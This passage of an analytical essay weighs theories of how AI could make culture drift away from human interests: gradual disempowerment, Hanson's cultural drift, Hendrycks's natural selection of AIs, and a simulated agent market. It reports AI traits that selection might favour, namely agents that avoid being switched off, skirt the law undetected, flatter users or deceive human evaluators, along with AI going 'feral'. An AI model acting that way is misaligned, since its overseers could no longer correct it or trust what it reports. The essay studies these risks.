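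Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. These would show whether the answers change users' beliefs. To test the whole loop, researchers would also need to train one new model on messages from users who received altered answers and another on messages from the other users, then compare the two models' effects on new users.

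## Whether culture could drift away from human interests

Experiments on the feedback loop between models and users could cover a few years at most, so claims about culture in fifty or a hundred years rest mainly on theory. The best-known theories imply opposite remedies.

### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover by AI. Their argument about culture goes roughly like this:

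1. Until now, a practice could last only if living, functioning people carried it. Practices that ruined their carriers tended to disappear.
2. AI takes over more of the work of producing, choosing and passing on culture, because it is cheaper and often better at it.
3. A practice can then spread whether or not it leaves people healthy, solvent or alive.
4. Competition rewards practices that spread, including some that harm people.
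5. The economy and the state also come to need people less, so they stop correcting the damage.

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) illustrates the old limit on harmful ideas with a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody seems to hold the belief today. Kulveit compares it to a virus that spreads badly because it kills its hosts too quickly. A virus that lives mainly in another species has no such limit on how deadly it can be to people, and neither would an idea that spreads mainly from one AI to another.

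The example is weaker than it looks, because the Xhosa outlived the belief. One commenter on the essay pointed out that there are now more than 9 million of them. Much of the correction therefore probably came from survivors who had seen the prophecy fail. That kind of correction requires people to notice a failure and be free to change course. They could still do both if machines passed on most ideas, though it might be harder.

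The same commenter objected that the argument would also imply that the world's culture should have evolved to destroy the Xhosa, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa carriers either. That hasn't happened. Selection can operate without regard to people's welfare and still not favor ideas that harm them.

Suppose that when people do the copying, a harmful practice leaves 30% fewer copies than a harmless one because it damages its carriers. The table shows how many copies the harmful practice leaves for each copy the harmless one leaves.

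| Share of copying done by machines | If machines are indifferent | If machines favour the harmful practice by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 1.06 |

If machines copy without preference, the harmful practice always declines, but more slowly as they do more of the copying. Its share falls from 50% to 1% in 13 rounds when people do all the copying, and in about 150 rounds when machines do 90% of it. The practice spreads only if machines copy it preferentially and do more than three quarters of the copying. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why machines would preferentially copy something harmful.

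Kulveit suggests that the fittest ideas will be those that persuade people to spend resources spreading them through AI. The possibilities Kulveit lists include a belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and an ideology that restricts people's freedom in order to protect them from harm. The only real feedback loop in the essay is much milder. In 2024 Google's AI recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza, based on an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when recommending glue. People found the recipe funny, and there is no sign that many of them made it.

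The argument is stronger because culture is linked to the economy and the state. People influence all three systems directly, by voting and buying things, and indirectly, because the systems need their work. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, and a loss in one system could cause losses in the others. People without wages buy less, so producers have less reason to cater to their tastes. Companies that profit from AI can pay for stories in favour of giving it more freedom, and voters who like those stories may support laws that leave people with even less money. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, people will probably lose out to other people working with AI before they have to compete with AI working on its own.

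### Hanson's worry: too little competition

The economist Robin Hanson thinks culture started going wrong long before AI. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and differed greatly from one another. War, famine and disease often destroyed the ones with bad norms, and neighbouring cultures replaced them. Now a single elite culture dominates the world, cultures rarely die, and people admire activists who change norms quickly.

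Hanson calls the result cultural drift. The term usually means change by chance, but Hanson also uses it for a steady return to natural inclinations, such as laziness, that older cultures had trained people out of. Drift affects norms that people have to share, because testing these requires whole cultures to differ and compete. It does not affect technology and business practices, since one person or company can try something new alone.

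The Price equation makes the claim more exact. Suppose every culture has a score for how well its norms help it survive, and the average score would fall by 0.1 points per generation without selection. If each extra point raises a culture's relative fitness by s, selection raises the average score by s times the variance of the scores each generation.

| | Variance | s | Selection adds | Net change |
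|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many cultures, harsh selection | 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Similar cultures, harsh selection | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Many cultures, mild selection | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Losing either variety or selection is enough to turn improvement into decline, and Hanson thinks we have lost both.

Hanson's main example is falling fertility. He projects that world population and the economy will peak, innovation will nearly stop, and insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, will eventually take over. At that rate, a group of one million would pass one billion in 200 years.

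Fertility is falling in much of the world, but that doesn't show that weak competition between cultures is the cause. A culture counts as "adaptive" if it lasts, even if it makes its members miserable. Hanson answers that a lineage that disappears can't achieve any of its other goals, which is a reason to want a culture to survive but not to want whichever culture survives best.

### Hendrycks's worry: plenty of competition

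Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects the opposite problem. He argues that AI agents already meet the conditions for natural selection, or soon will, because companies give them different goals and limits, base new agents on old ones, and copy the agents that work best.

An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it may earn more. An agent that would be disruptive to switch off will probably stay on. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help an agent spread at others' expense, even if the agent doesn't intend this. Competing companies would then adopt selfish agents to gain an advantage, just as they adopt fast ones.

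The goals and instructions that companies copy from one agent to another are cultural traits too. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied how these traits evolve. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent earned 100 units per answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid 500 units for each wrong answer, while in another they paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the model made a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In a third condition, agents paid nothing, and the researchers replaced two random agents per round. Each condition had ten runs.

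| Condition | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer | Original lineages left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Charging for tokens nearly eliminated accuracy, although the market put no price on accuracy. Claude needs to write out its working to get these sums right, and the surviving instructions told it not to (one read "Silence is mandatory"). The agents couldn't have schemed, since nobody told them the rules or how they were doing. If anything, rewriting alone improved accuracy, which rose under random replacement, though not by a statistically significant amount.

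This is good evidence that selection for one trait can ruin another, but much weaker evidence for selfish AI, because buyers in the token market paid for wrong answers and never complained. Selection also had variation to act on even with a single underlying model, so a world that depends on one company's model could still have plenty of it.

### Opposite remedies

Hanson's decline happens only when there is too little variety and selection, while Hendrycks's runaway change needs plenty of both. They can't both be right about the same trait at the same time, but they could be right about different ones. For example, AI agents might evolve quickly while the norms people share barely improve. Runaway change can also lead to uniformity. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

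The proposed remedies are harder to reconcile. Hendrycks wants to reduce competitive pressure through limits on AI agents, careful design of their motives, and institutions that reward cooperation. Hanson considers dividing the world into many insular groups, though this would greatly reduce innovation. In the model by Zhong and colleagues, boundaries between groups also protected useful practices. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that capitalism will be free to shape AI cultures, and fears that laws forcing AI to follow human culture will prevent this. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* explains why selection among AIs would be strong. Because people could copy digital workers faster than the economy grows, the workers' wages would fall to the bare minimum, and those that couldn't earn it would disappear.

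That is close to the future Hendrycks warns about. One of Hanson's readers asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation is to cut people out. Competition among AI cultures helps people only if the cultures that serve people win, so the disagreement returns to Kulveit's question of whether success will still depend on human welfare.

### Payment, votes and attention

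The fullest reply to Kulveit and colleagues is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It accepts that AI may produce most culture but points out that people will still pay for it. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but profits go to the companies' owners, who are people. Governments could also tax any income that AIs did earn. Few people would pay for content promoting an ideology that called for people's deaths. People who consumed harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

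A commenter on *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* argued that laws and elections also protect people. In Belgium, for example, the police would arrest anyone who stole a citizen's investments, and a government that let the unemployed starve would lose the next election. The commenter concluded that disaster would require somebody to overthrow the government or cancel the elections, which is a serious danger but not a gradual one. Kulveit replies that money and votes don't help people whose preferences have themselves been captured, and says the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle.

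The reply about payment applies better to humanity as a whole than to most individuals. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so culture could come to serve a few thousand owners very well and everyone else badly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats this concentration of power as far more likely than the disempowerment of all humans.

If machines buy things on people's behalf, people's wishes still count, but the machines' preferences determine whatever the instructions leave out. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, those preferences differed sharply from people's. Advertisers would also have to influence the machines first, so control of human attention would be worth less.

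If machines have their own money, the reply gets weaker as their share of wealth grows. That share can grow without theft. If people and AI systems earn the same returns, and people give AI systems a small part of their wealth every year, the AI systems' share will keep rising.

| Given away each year | Human share after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% |

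But ordinary competition doesn't force owners to transfer ownership to AIs. An owner can let an AI invest without supervision and still keep the profits. People would have to want AIs to own things, so the economic part of the argument relies on a cultural change that the argument is supposed to explain. The effects could build on each other, but only once something started the change, such as affection for chatbots or a campaign for AI rights.

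A gradual problem also gives people time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that technical progress will continue, when strikes, lawsuits or bans could interrupt it. The best reply to this objection is that people may not notice the problem. *Memetic Capture* (2026) includes this in its definition of capture, in which AI displaces people from culture and they can no longer recognise that this has happened.

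### Small audiences and earlier media

Cheap production should help small cultures most. If translating a novel costs $10,000 and each reader brings in $5, the translation needs 2,000 readers to break even. At $100, it needs 20. A language with a few thousand speakers could have films, textbooks and games that no publisher would have paid for before. Some people expect AI to keep splitting audiences into smaller groups, as the internet has, which would make a single world culture less likely.

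Low production costs don't guarantee distinctive work. A Basque film whose plot, jokes and manners come from a model trained mostly on English increases the amount of Basque content but adds little to cultural variety. To produce something more distinctive, models would have to learn from the community's own work, and its members would need to correct them.

This reply holds up fairly well if machines become the main readers. An AI agent that can read the English edition of a book has little use for a Basque one, so machine readers would enlarge the audience for major languages and make the audience for small ones look even smaller by comparison. But a work that needs only 20 readers can survive without a larger audience. Its community would still need some money, free time and a way to find its own work among everything else.

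Critics once feared that radio and television would leave everyone with the same tastes, but cable channels and websites later gave audiences far more choice. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites Farrell and colleagues' comparison of large models with print, which suggests that societies could adapt to these models too.

This history is only partly reassuring. If Hanson is right that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, the people who feared uniformity were partly right, even if new kinds of variety appeared later. Print and broadcasting also had human audiences, so a dull radio station lost its listeners. A machine reader doesn't stop reading dull material unless somebody builds it to, so this history is weak evidence about a culture made for machines.

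### Breeding AI on purpose

People can direct selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development to domestication. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose docile ones. Developers and customers can do the same with AI, even in a ruthless market, so competition need not favour selfishness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that AI will tend towards sycophancy rather than a wish to dominate, because people select it for being useful.

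That would be reassuring, but it only partly answers Hendrycks, who also lists sycophancy among the harmful traits that selection favours. A culture full of flattering machines could serve people badly even if none of the machines sought power.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows that if fooling human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success, selection will favour both real ability and deception. Suppose AI designs vary equally and independently in the two, and evaluators see only the sum. If developers copy the top tenth, those designs will on average be 1.24 standard deviations above the original mean in both ability and deception. Selecting the top tenth on an objective test of ability would instead raise average ability by 1.75 standard deviations and leave deception unchanged. Harris therefore recommends objective criteria, which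 exist for programming and arithmetic but not for songs, manners or political ideas.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would be dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without supervision. Researchers disagree about how close that is. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think the danger could come before AI reaches human-level intelligence, and they want humans to keep central control of reproduction, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises as "absolute and complete" control. Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that we are further from an ecosystem scenario than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle,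 under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against irreversible harm.

This reply is weakened more than the others if machines become the main buyers, because people would no longer be doing the selecting, like a breeder who lets the dogs choose which dogs to breed. Change could also speed up. By natural selection alone, a variant with a 10% advantage that starts as one in a million takes about 145 rounds to reach half the population. A system that can recognise the advantage and redesign itself may need only one round. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that such agent-directed evolution can adapt faster than natural selection, but warns that it may also reach mistaken objectives faster, without correcting them.

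### Telling the outcomes apart

These theories will stay hard to judge until researchers agree on what evidence would count against them. Measuring variety within communities separately from differences between communities would help.

| Outcome | Variety within communities | Differences between communities | What happens to new traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Falls | Shrink | Few last |
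| Fragmentation | Falls or stays level | Grow | They last but rarely spread to other communities |
| Drift away from human interests | Could rise or fall | Could grow or shrink | Many that spread are ones people would reject after trying alternatives |
| Renewed diversity | Rises | Persist or grow | Many last, and some spread to other communities |

Variety can fall without selection. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, random replacement alone cut 20 lineages to about 7. To show selection among songs or slogans, researchers would need a similar baseline, such as the Yule process that Adamic and colleagues used for status updates.

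Drift away from human interests is the hardest outcome to detect, because it can happen at any level of variety. Kulveit expects that it "will probably feel fine", since people will develop a culture in which they believe this. If so, satisfaction surveys are useless, but a theory that treats contentment as a symptom is also very hard to refute. In a fairer test, people would live with two alternatives, such as a month with an AI companion and a month in a club, before choosing which to keep. Researchers could then compare how the traits people keep spread in markets where people choose and in markets where machines choose. If those traits spread only where people choose, Kulveit's argument would gain a lot of support. If they spread equally well in both, it would lose some.

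In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators should assess whether an AI agent can evolve as well as what it can do. The distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is of little use to regulators unless they can measure when a system has moved from one to the other.

People can also test whether they could still reverse their decisions about AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that handing tasks to AI becomes an existential concern only when people permanently lose the means to revise its objectives, rules and authority. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, so that decision was still easy to reverse. A newspaper, school system or ministry could test itself by switching off its AI systems for a week each year and recording which work stopped and whether anyone still knew how to do it.
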